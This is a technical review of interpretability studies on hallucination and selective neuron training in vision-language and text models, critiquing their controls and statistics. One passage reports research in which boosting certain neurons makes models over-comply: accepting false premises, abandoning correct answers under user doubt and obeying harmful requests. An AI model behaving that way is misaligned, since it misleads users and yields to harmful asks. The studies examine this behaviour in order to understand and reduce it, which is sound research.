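Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, point out a problem with subtracting one model from the other. If $V$ is the vision-language model, $R$ the trained text model and $B$ the same text model before its reasoning training, then

$$R-V=(B-V)+(R-B).$$

Only the second part comes from reasoning training. For example, if a weight is 0.30 in $V$, 0.50 in $B$ and 0.51 in $R$, then $R$ and $V$ differ by 0.21, but reasoning training accounts for just 0.01 of that. Cui and colleagues' method transfers both parts together.

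Ji and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3-VL-8B, adding 5 per cent of each:

| What they added | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 42.0 |
| Old differences only, $B-V$ | 74.7 | 41.5 |
| Whole difference, $R-V$ | 76.7 | 45.3 |
| Old differences and a random direction | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Old differences and the strongest direction of $R-B$ | 81.0 | 52.0 |

They chose one direction for each weight matrix and scaled it to the size of the full reasoning update. The random directions had the same size, and the scores in that row are averages over ten runs. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, not only its size. But a direction in a weight matrix generally involves all of its neurons, so a successful transfer doesn't show that a few shared neurons hold the ability.

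### Training only the neurons for translation

*MNAFT* is about reading text in a picture in one language and writing it in another, for example translating a Chinese product photograph into English. Li and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and selected neurons in both the image encoder and the language model:

1. Run the model on instructions such as "What is the text in the picture?" and on translation requests.
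2. Score each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the model's error, a variant of Schwettmann and colleagues' score for nouns.
3. Add up the scores by layer, and keep only the most important layers.
4. Within these layers, compare each neuron's scores across the translation tasks. Neurons whose scores vary little count as general, and the others as specific to certain languages.
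5. Train the general neurons and those specific to the target task. Freeze the other languages' neurons and all the remaining layers.

Li and colleagues write that this preserves the knowledge in the general neurons, which is odd, because those neurons are among the ones they train. They don't state how many neurons they train in total.

It is also doubtful that the neurons are "language-specific", because the six translation tasks come from four datasets with different kinds of pictures. One dataset consists of shop photographs, and another of sentences on artificial backgrounds in random colours. French occurs only in the artificial pictures, so a neuron that responds to plain backgrounds could look like a French neuron. German to English occurs in two of the datasets, but Li and colleagues do not report checking whether they found the same neurons with both.

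They trained on 100,000 examples per task and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which updates all layers, and with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. The table gives scores on METEOR, which measures similarity to a reference translation and allows for synonyms:

| Task | No training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | MNAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
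| Chinese to English, shop photographs | 44.8 | 68.5 | 62.2 | 75.1 |
| German to English, artificial pictures | 46.5 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| French to English, artificial pictures | 49.4 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| German to English, real pictures | 28.4 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 79.8 |
| English to German, real pictures | 31.3 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 54.7 |
| English to Chinese | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

MNAFT has the highest score in every row, and it also scored highest on all six tasks in two larger models. Its lead is less consistent on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. For German to English on artificial pictures, LoRA scores 38.4 on BLEU and MNAFT scores 38.0, although MNAFT leads by 11 points on METEOR.

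Each test set has only 100 items, and Li and colleagues used the same items to select the neurons. They consider this harmless because the selection doesn't change any weights. But the gradient depends on the correct translation, so the test answers influenced the choice of neurons to train, an advantage the competing methods didn't have. The advantage may be small, but selecting the neurons with 100 other pictures would have avoided it.

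Another result makes the size of the gains uncertain. To check neuron selection, Li and colleagues trained all neurons in both the image and language layers, which by their description should be nearly the same as full fine-tuning. This scored 61.6 on the shop photographs, while full fine-tuning scored 68.5. MNAFT's lead of 6.6 points on that task is hard to interpret if two nearly identical methods can differ by 6.9 points.

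### What a random subset would show

If the gains are real, they may arise because the selected neurons are specialised for the task, which would make training them unusually effective. But training only a few weights, whichever they are, also limits how much a model can forget or overfit, and this could explain the gains too. Training an equal number of random neurons would separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such control. They also don't test whether the model forgot anything, although avoiding damage to existing knowledge is one of their main reasons for the method.

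Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ran both tests on text models. They selected neurons that are steadily active on the training questions, 12 to 17 per cent of the total for a set of mathematics problems. The first number in each cell below is accuracy on those problems after training, and the second is the average on three general benchmarks:

| Model | No training | All weights | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
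|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 / 68.6 | 84.9 / 58.1 | 62.2 / 63.3 | 87.6 / 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 / 66.9 | 77.7 / 63.5 | 64.4 / 65.8 | 79.9 / 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 / 60.6 | 57.2 / 47.2 | 42.3 / 53.4 | 58.0 / 56.0 |

Training random neurons reduces forgetting compared with training the whole model, so part of the benefit of selective training does not depend on specialisation. But the model learns the task far less well from training random neurons than from training the selected ones, so the choice of neurons also matters.

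The choice of neurons may matter simply because the same change to an output row has a larger effect when the neuron is more active, as with the edits in NAM's test. Wu and colleagues' rule tends to select active neurons, while a random set contains many that are nearly inactive.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is part of the same problem. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trained random subsets of a model's weights and got results comparable to standard methods, but only with much larger learning rates. The best rate could be as high as 0.1 when training 0.001 per cent of the weights, whereas Wu and colleagues used 0.00001 for the mathematics problems. Their subsets were far larger and needed a smaller increase in the rate, but a random control with its own learning rate might have come closer to the selected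 neurons' results.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained Llama 3.1 on an English reasoning task and tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. For each test language, they trained the English neurons, that language's neurons or both, and accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between these choices. Training random neurons gave similar results. But they also trained the attention layers every time, and most of the learning may have happened there, so the experiment can't rule out that the choice of neurons matters.

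Even if training the selected neurons worked better than training equally active random ones, this would show that they are a good place to add an ability, not that they served it before training. A better test of MNAFT's language-specific neurons would be to swap the sets, for example by training the neurons chosen for French on Chinese translation. If the model learned just as well, the neurons would be useful for translating text in pictures but not specific to a language.

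## Object hallucination traced to units in the image encoder

Object hallucination occurs when an assistant describes or affirms an object that is not in the image, such as a fork on a dinner table that has none. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to the image encoder's output, before the language model has processed anything. The "neurons" in the title are units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they trained on LLaVA-1.5's image features, not neurons of the assistant itself.

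### CHAIR and POPE

Lyu and colleagues rely mainly on two measures of hallucination. The older one, CHAIR, scores captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

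In one of their examples, a model's caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first version and 1 on the second. If the model's only other caption correctly mentioned a woman and a phone, the scores for both captions together would be 1/5 and 1/2.

A program counts objects by matching words to the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, so it misses hallucinated objects of any other kind. The scores also depend on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured a CHAIR$_i$ of 10.5 per cent for the original LLaVA when they asked for a short caption, and 18.8 per cent when they asked for a brief description.

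They introduced POPE as a more stable alternative. It consists of yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For each photograph, three questions are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ only in their absent objects. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses the most common ones in COCO, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a dinner table without a fork, the random version might ask about a zebra and the adversarial version about a fork.

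Besides accuracy, POPE reports the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct "yes"}}{2\times\text{correct "yes"}+\text{wrong "yes"}+\text{wrong "no"}}.$$

A model that always answers "yes" is 50 per cent accurate and has an F1 score of 66.7. The original LLaVA came close to this, answering "yes" to 95 per cent of the questions in the random version, with an F1 score of 68.7.

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check every photograph. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3 per cent should have been labelled "no" and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. For accurate models, label errors can outnumber the models' real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers that were given after a single look at the picture and counted as wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were too ambiguous to count,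 and 56 were still wrong.

### How the autoencoder computes its units

The autoencoder compares each patch's vector $v$ of 1,024 numbers with 65,536 directions, 64 for each number, and gives each direction a unit. It sets negative results to zero and keeps at most the 20 largest:

$$z(v)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z(v)+b.$$

The second formula rebuilds the image vector by adding up the output directions of the active units, each scaled by that unit's activation. Training makes the rebuilt vector $\hat v$ as close as possible to the original. Because only a few units can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific. Lyu and colleagues show units for corn, oranges and dogs in Christmas hats. Setting such a unit to zero removes one direction from the image vector without switching off any neurons in LLaVA.

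The researchers trained the autoencoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and analysed it on COCO. For each image they listed the 20 most active units. Ten of the roughly 65,000 units were on the list for every image. These ten respond to general textures and areas of colour. Their activations are large, typically between 10 and 80, while most of the top 40 units have activations between 5 and 15. The other units on the lists are specific to certain images, such as those with cats or grass.

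### Setting the units to zero

Lyu and colleagues then set each kind of unit to zero, tested LLaVA-1.5 on the random version of POPE, and published the accuracy and F1 score. The answer to half of the questions is "yes", so these two numbers are enough to calculate how often the model made each kind of mistake. The last two columns show the calculated rates.

| Units set to zero | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Present objects missed (%) | Absent objects affirmed (%) |
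|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63 | 84.99 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Always active | 84.68 | 85.08 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Image-specific | 63.08 | 57.36 | 50.3 | 23.5 |
| Random | 84.31 | 84.65 | 13.5 | 17.9 |

Removing the image-specific units mainly makes the model miss objects that are present. It misses half of them, up from 13 per cent, while hallucinated objects rise only from 17.8 to 23.5 per cent. Missed objects account for some 560 of the roughly 650 additional wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues conclude that these units are the "primary drivers of hallucinations", but erasing much of the picture would be expected to produce this result, which is weak evidence about why LLaVA hallucinates when the picture is intact.

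The random control is very weak. Lyu and colleagues drew the random units from outside the 20 most active. Each of an image's 576 patches has at most 20 active units, so at most 11,520 different units, or 18 per cent of the total, can be active anywhere in the image. At least four in five of the units outside the top 20 are therefore already at zero, and setting them to zero changes nothing. The share of active units is probably much lower than 18 per cent, since neighbouring patches often show the same thing.

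The always-active units are a better control, though Lyu and colleagues don't present them as one. They have the largest activations, yet removing them has no effect, so the damage from removing image-specific units isn't simply due to the amount of activity removed. Another useful test would be to remove the units for one object and ask about a different one. If removing the grass units made LLaVA miss the dog, the effect would be less specific than the units' names suggest.

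### A black apple and a sheep

Four worked cases come closer to explaining hallucinations on ordinary pictures. In one, LLaVA is given a picture of a bowl of fruit with a black apple in it and answers that the apple is red. Unit 2836, which responds to red strawberries, is strongly active, more so than the units for apples. When Lyu and colleagues suppress it, the answer changes to "black". Strengthening two apple units, 3085 and 1941, has the same effect.

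This is a mistake about colour, since the apple is in the picture. It's also unclear why a stronger "apple" signal should lead to "black", when most apples are red or green. Perhaps "black" was already almost as likely as the original answer, and many different changes would have switched the output. Changing a few unrelated units by the same amount would test this.

The second picture shows two people walking with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA describes the sheep correctly but answers "yes" when asked whether there is a dog. A dog unit, number 2480, is active along with the sheep units. When Lyu and colleagues set the dog unit to −10, the answer changes to "no".

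The value −10 is a problem because the autoencoder never produces negative activations. Setting the unit to zero would remove the false signal, but setting it to −10 also pushes the image vector away from "dog", which might make LLaVA deny a dog that is plainly visible. Lyu and colleagues show that in pictures that contain a dog, setting one dog unit to −100, or three to −10 each, removes the dog from the description. Setting a dog unit to 50 adds a dog to the description of a simple picture of birds, and a more crowded scene takes 500. The units can evidently control what LLaVA describes, but an intervention that works just as well on real dogs can't show that the unit's normal activity caused the hallucinated dog.

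In the remaining two cases, LLaVA wrongly reports a tennis ball near a player's racket and a fork among cakes and fruit. Each time, a unit for the missing object is active, and suppressing it corrects the answer. These cases suggest that the false object is already present in the image features, because the autoencoder gets no input from the language model. But four selected examples can't establish how often this happens. One would also need to know how often the fork unit is active on tables where LLaVA correctly reports no fork.

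### Steering with a noisy copy

Nobody can pick the right unit by hand for every picture, so Lyu and colleagues automated the correction. Contrastive Neuron Steering runs the encoder twice, once on the picture $v$ and once on a copy $v'$ with random noise added. It then moves each unit further in the direction of the difference:

$$\tilde z=z(v)+\lambda\,\big(z(v)-z(v')\big).$$

The strength $\lambda$ works best at 1. For the ten always-active units, the method sets the difference to zero, so they keep their original values. The decoder turns the result back into image vectors, and LLaVA continues as usual. Here is an invented example with $\lambda=1$:

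| Unit | Clean picture | Noisy copy | Difference | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Dog | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Noise weakens the sheep unit and strengthens the dog unit, so steering does the reverse and removes the hallucinated dog. But the method doesn't use any information about which animal is actually in the image. If noise had lowered the dog unit from 2 to 0, steering would have doubled it to 4. The method therefore depends on noise weakening correct signals more than false ones.

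The individual units also matter less here than the name implies. The decoder is linear, so without the exception for always-active units, the steered image vector is

$$\hat v+\lambda(\hat v-\hat v').$$

This just pushes the whole rebuilt vector away from its noisy version, and one could do much the same without an autoencoder. Only the exception needs separate units. When Lyu and colleagues left it out, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 55.1 to 52.4 per cent, while the full method lowered it to 51.2 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on telling units apart. A direct comparison with steering on the original vectors would show how much the autoencoder adds.

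### Scores with steering

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on five assistants, with an autoencoder trained on each one's image features:

| Model | POPE random, accuracy (%) | POPE adversarial, accuracy (%) | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Hallucinated share of objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 84.63 → 87.76 | 75.87 → 79.16 | 55.1 → 51.2 | 16.4 → 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 83.27 → 86.28 | 75.12 → 78.34 | 50.4 → 47.6 | 14.7 → 13.4 |
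| InstructBLIP | 83.33 → 86.48 | 74.17 → 77.62 | 57.4 → 52.2 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 85.17 → 88.23 | 82.53 → 85.86 | 52.1 → 48.7 | 16.7 → 14.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.23 → 87.18 | 79.37 → 82.57 | 30.2 → 29.2 | 10.9 → 9.6 |

Every score improved, with POPE rising by about three points and the share of captions with a hallucinated object falling by one to five points. The CHAIR gains don't seem to come from the models mentioning fewer objects, which can also improve the score. On AMBER, another test of descriptions, steering raised the share of pictured objects that LLaVA-1.5 covered from 51.0 to 52.4 per cent and lowered the share of its answers with a hallucination from 36.4 to 34.7 per cent. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, the gains were below one point.

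On POPE's adversarial version, much of LLaVA-1.5's gain comes from missing fewer present objects rather than from hallucinating less. By the same calculation as before, steering lowers the share of present objects that the model misses from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, but lowers the share of absent objects that it affirms only from 35.2 to 33.6 per cent. On the random version, hallucinations fall more clearly, from 17.8 to 13.3 per cent. The results for present objects are odd, because all three versions contain the same questions about them. Without steering, LLaVA recognises 87 per cent of these objects each time, but with steering it recognises 88.8 per cent in the random version and 91.9 per cent in the adversarial one.

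The starting scores are also low. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 88.5 per cent for an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B on the random version, higher than Lyu and colleagues' score with steering. Lyu and colleagues sampled the model's words partly at random, which can turn a correct "no" into a "yes" when the two are close in probability. Steering might help partly by widening that gap. Repeating the test while always choosing the most probable word would show how much of the gain remains.

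The method doesn't appear to harm other abilities, at least in LLaVA-1.5. The model's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users about their own photographs, rose from 50.0 to 50.9 per cent. Its scores on three broader benchmarks also rose slightly: from 1,865 to 1,884 on MME, from 64.8 to 65.9 on LLaVA-Wild and from 31.1 to 32.4 on MM-Vet. Answers took 14 per cent longer, whereas visual contrastive decoding, an earlier method that compares the word probabilities for a clean and a noisy picture, doubles the time.

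### From damaged features to ordinary mistakes

Lyu and colleagues claim both that damaged image features can cause hallucinations and that most hallucinations in ordinary use arise this way. The two claims need different evidence.

The first claim has good support. When Lyu and colleagues added increasing noise to pictures, the image-specific units changed, the always-active ones stayed largely stable, and LLaVA made more mistakes on POPE. In one series, LLaVA first identifies a camera as a Konica Minolta. With more noise, it calls the camera a Nikon, although the camera unit has lost only about 6 per cent of its activation since the first noisy picture. With very heavy noise, the unit is almost silent and LLaVA describes a colourful patterned object, which may accurately describe what remains of the picture.

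Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with worse and better image features. Its average accuracy on POPE, normally 84.2 per cent, fell to 73.9 with noisy pictures, 75.1 with pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, and 82.2 with a weaker encoder, and rose to 86.4 with a stronger one. Accuracy again counts both hallucinated and missed objects as errors, but the researchers also flipped LLaVA's answer about a chosen object by making small changes to pixels. False signals can also occur without added noise. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a simple classifier applied to LLaVA's internal vectors detected strong signs of a bench at some image tokens, and LLaVA then described a bench that wasn't there.

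The second claim is much less certain. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, support it with a test in which they replaced each picture with a correct written list of its objects. The language model from LLaVA 7B then scored 100 per cent on POPE's random version, compared with 87.4 per cent for LLaVA with pictures. They conclude that the main cause is the encoder or the projector. However, the list contains the answer, so the test shows only that the language model can read a list. It could still fail to use correct information that arrives as image tokens.

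Some object hallucinations seem to arise after the image encoder. *NoLan* (2026) took questions from POPE's random version on which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated and tested the model's CLIP encoder separately. The encoder's output still indicated with high accuracy whether the object was present, so in these cases the mistake must have arisen later, for example from the language model's learned associations about which objects go together.

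An encoder can also score poorly because of how it is tested. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, used CLIP to choose the one caption without hallucinated objects from a set. When they compared each picture with whole captions, CLIP chose correctly for 22.6 per cent of COCO pictures. When they averaged in a separate comparison for each noun, this rose to 62.2 per cent, with no change to the encoder. Many errors remained, so the encoder may well cause some hallucinations.

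Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that image features matter most for short answers, while language habits have more influence on long descriptions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of pictures that differed only by small pixel changes that flip an answer. Its average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell only from 50.8 to 49.4 per cent.

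## Object hallucination traced to parts of the language model

Some object hallucinations arise after the image encoder, in the projector or the language model. The most detailed attempt to link a language model's false output to single neurons is *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which searched six text-only models for feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts a confident wrong answer to a factual question. That mistake differs from reporting an object that isn't in the image, so the results apply to object hallucination only by analogy.

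### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The selection works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times with random sampling. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without admitting doubt.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the words that contain the actual answer, such as a name.
3. Calculate each neuron's share of its block's output, and average this share over the answer words and over the other words separately.
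4. Train a classifier to tell the answer words of wrong answers from everything else, including the answer words of correct answers.
5. Keep the neurons to which the classifier gives a positive weight.

With the activation $a_j$ and output row $v_j$ from before, the share in step 3 is

$$c_j=\frac{\lVert a_jv_j\rVert}{\lVert\sum_k a_kv_k\rVert}.$$

Like Cui and colleagues' importance score, it does not depend on which words the neuron promotes. The classifier is sparse because its training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. At most 0.035 per cent of a model's neurons remain.

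To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues used new questions, half of them answered wrongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They also trained classifiers on equal numbers of random neurons. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, with the random neurons second:

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
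| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons clearly predict wrong answers, except for invented things in Llama 3.1 8B. But the random neurons usually do better than guessing too, so many neurons must contain some information about whether an answer is wrong.

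### Forcing the neurons on

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance. They tested whether a model accepts a false premise (as in a question about cats' feathers), follows a passage with false information, gives up a correct answer when the user doubts it, or obeys a harmful request. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant on all four tests, although compliance sometimes dipped as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to give people what they ask for, and that wrong answers are one result.

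The effect seems moderate. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If the unit is percentage points per unit of the factor, tripling the activations raises compliance by 7 to 9 points compared with switching the neurons off. One of the tests is also a doubtful measure of over-compliance, because a model that answers from the passage it is given is following the test's instructions.

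More seriously, Gao and colleagues describe no random control for the scaling, although they ran one for detection. Tripling the activations of other influential neurons might also make a model worse at refusing or correcting the user.

### Why a sparse classifier picks one of two similar neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and detection worked again. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma, the score was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

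They doubted, however, that the selected neurons are special. A sparse classifier has a known weakness when several inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose neurons A and B are near-duplicates, both inactive on correct answers. On wrong answers, A has a value of 1.0 and B a value of 1.1. To flag a wrong answer, the classifier needs a total score of 2, and it can reach this in several ways:

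| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score for a wrong answer | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.82 | 3.31 |

All three options predict equally well. The sparse classifier minimises the sum of absolute weights, so it keeps B and drops A. If A were slightly stronger in another sample of questions, the classifier would keep A instead. A classifier that penalises squared weights would use both. The sparse classifier's selection of B therefore doesn't show that B matters more in the model than A, and switching off B alone would leave A's contribution in place.

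Something like this seems to happen in Gemma. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained near the top of the ranking. Resampling the training questions also changed the selection, and on average two selections shared 45 to 69 per cent of their combined neurons. Correlations above 0.7 may be common throughout the model, so it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have one.

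The neurons also differ between kinds of question. TriviaQA and the biomedical questions shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and NQ-Open and the biomedical questions shared none. The overlaps are small but far above chance, given a total of 348,160 neurons. The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons did. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on the biomedical questions, which would be expected if different neurons can represent the same larger group.

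Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much poorer transfer. Across five models and six subjects, the average score fell from 0.78 when classifiers were tested on the subject they were trained on to 0.56 when they were tested on a different one. But the subjects include judging the mood of financial news and finding security flaws in code. A wrong label on such a task is an ordinary mistake rather than an invented fact, so it isn't surprising that different neurons predict it. They also retrained each classifier with different random seeds. On average, only 47 per cent of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. They interpret this overlap as evidence of a genuine signal, but it is also consistent with a classifier choosing among near-duplicate neurons.

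### What suppressing the neurons does

Cavus and colleagues report that switching the neurons off has a statistically significant effect that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
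| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

In Gemma, intervening on the selected neurons lowers accuracy by one percentage point more than intervening on random ones, or about five questions out of 500. The significance test compares the selected neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't establish that their effect differs from that of random neurons. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changes accuracy more than intervening on the selected ones, though in the opposite direction. The evidence that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones is therefore fairly weak.

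Accuracy also fell when the supposed hallucination neurons were turned off, although one might have hoped for fewer mistakes. This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A less compliant model might say "I don't know" more often and so lose accuracy without hallucinating more. Counting refusals separately would show whether they explain the drop.

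### Two groups of components in vision-language models

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison for object hallucination, covering five models, including LLaVA-v1.6 with the language model Mistral. The components it studies are much larger than neurons. Each is the whole attention part or the whole feed-forward block of one layer, so LLaVA's 32 layers give 64 components, and a single feed-forward component contains thousands of neurons.

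They measured each component's effect with activation patching, on 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE:

1. Run the model normally and record what every component outputs.
2. Run it again with noise added to the image tokens, strong enough to reduce accuracy to about 50 per cent.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but give one component its recorded output. Measure how far this moves the model towards the correct answer.

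Liu and colleagues assigned a component to the "visual grounding pathway" if it helped more on questions the model normally gets right, and to the "hallucination pathway" if it helped more on questions where the model hallucinates. They kept only components with a clear difference, which left 18 grounding and 30 hallucination components in LLaVA.

The names can mislead, because the selection rule would count a component as grounding even if it simply pushed towards whatever answer the model was about to give. Restoring such a component helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. The grounding components showed this pattern on average in all five models. Liu and colleagues interpret this switch from helping to hurting as visual evidence being redirected during hallucination, but the selection rule already favours components that behave this way.

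Even more oddly, restoring the hallucination components when a model hallucinated moved it slightly towards the correct answer, on average, in four of the five models. The case for calling them hallucination components therefore depends on the effect of weakening them.

### Weakening the components

Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5 and tested the models on other adversarial POPE questions. The last column follows from the published accuracy and hallucination rate:

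| Model | Components weakened | Absent objects affirmed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Present objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 of 30 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 8.5 → 15.4 |

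Hallucination falls by 40 to 76 per cent in relative terms, while accuracy falls by at most two points. Accuracy changes little because every model also misses more of the objects that are present, which offsets the drop in hallucination. Llama's share of missed objects more than doubles.

A model that had only become more reluctant to say "yes" would show the same pattern. One could test this by lowering the score of "yes" in the unmodified model until it hallucinates as rarely as the modified one, then comparing their accuracy. If the unmodified model did just as well, the choice of components would add nothing. The intervention also helped with questions about relations between objects in three models, but with attributes such as colour in only two. A uniform bias towards "no" should have helped everywhere, so it may not fully explain the results.

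For LLaVA, the fall from 5.0 to 3.0 per cent means six wrong answers instead of ten on 200 questions about absent objects. Weakening only the three or five strongest components raised the rate to 6.5 per cent. Weakening all 30 lowered it to 1.5 per cent but also reduced accuracy by 9.0 points. By the same calculation, the model then missed 39.5 per cent of present objects.

The figures for Qwen, Llama and the smaller InternVL3 are also flawed, because they probably include the 100 questions that Liu and colleagues used to choose the settings. They describe a test on 400 held-out questions, but a rate of 8.4 per cent is impossible with 200 questions about absent objects. The percentages do fit the full set of 500 questions.

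The random control supports the choice of components. In the three models tested this way, weakening the same number of randomly chosen components raised the hallucination rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Completely removing the grounding components reduced accuracy to 50 or 51 per cent in all five models, and four of them then answered "no" to every question.

Liu and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the two groups have separate functions. However, they removed the grounding components completely and only weakened the others. When they halved the grounding components of the larger InternVL3, hallucination fell from 20 to 8 per cent and accuracy rose from 87 to 89 per cent. That test had only 100 questions, but its results give little reason to think that one group supports seeing and the other hallucination.

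### Ablating feed-forward neurons in an assistant

Very few published experiments on hallucination switch off chosen feed-forward neurons in a vision-language assistant. The clearest example, *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), changed 900 neurons at once. No experiment seems to have shown that any single neuron causes an assistant to report an object that isn't in the image.

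Kim and colleagues looked for neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B that respond to a mismatch between a word and a picture. They built 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each picture, they asked one question that matched it and one that matched the other picture in the pair. LLaVA answered 95.2 per cent of the matching questions correctly but only 48.0 per cent of the mismatched ones, because it often answered yes when asked about something the picture didn't show, such as whether the dog in the meadow was on a bed.

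They then compared each neuron's activation at words for present things with its activation at words for absent things. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of these activations that fall into the $k$-th range of values, the score is

$$S=1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}.$$

The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if a neuron is strongly active on 20 per cent of present words and 80 per cent of absent words, and weakly active on the rest, its score is 0.2. High scores were most common in the middle layers, so Kim and colleagues took the top 100 neurons from each of layers 8 to 16, about 0.26 per cent of the total.

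| Intervention | Correct when the thing is present (%) | Correct when it is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 48.0 |
| Selected neurons off | 96.0 | 41.5 |
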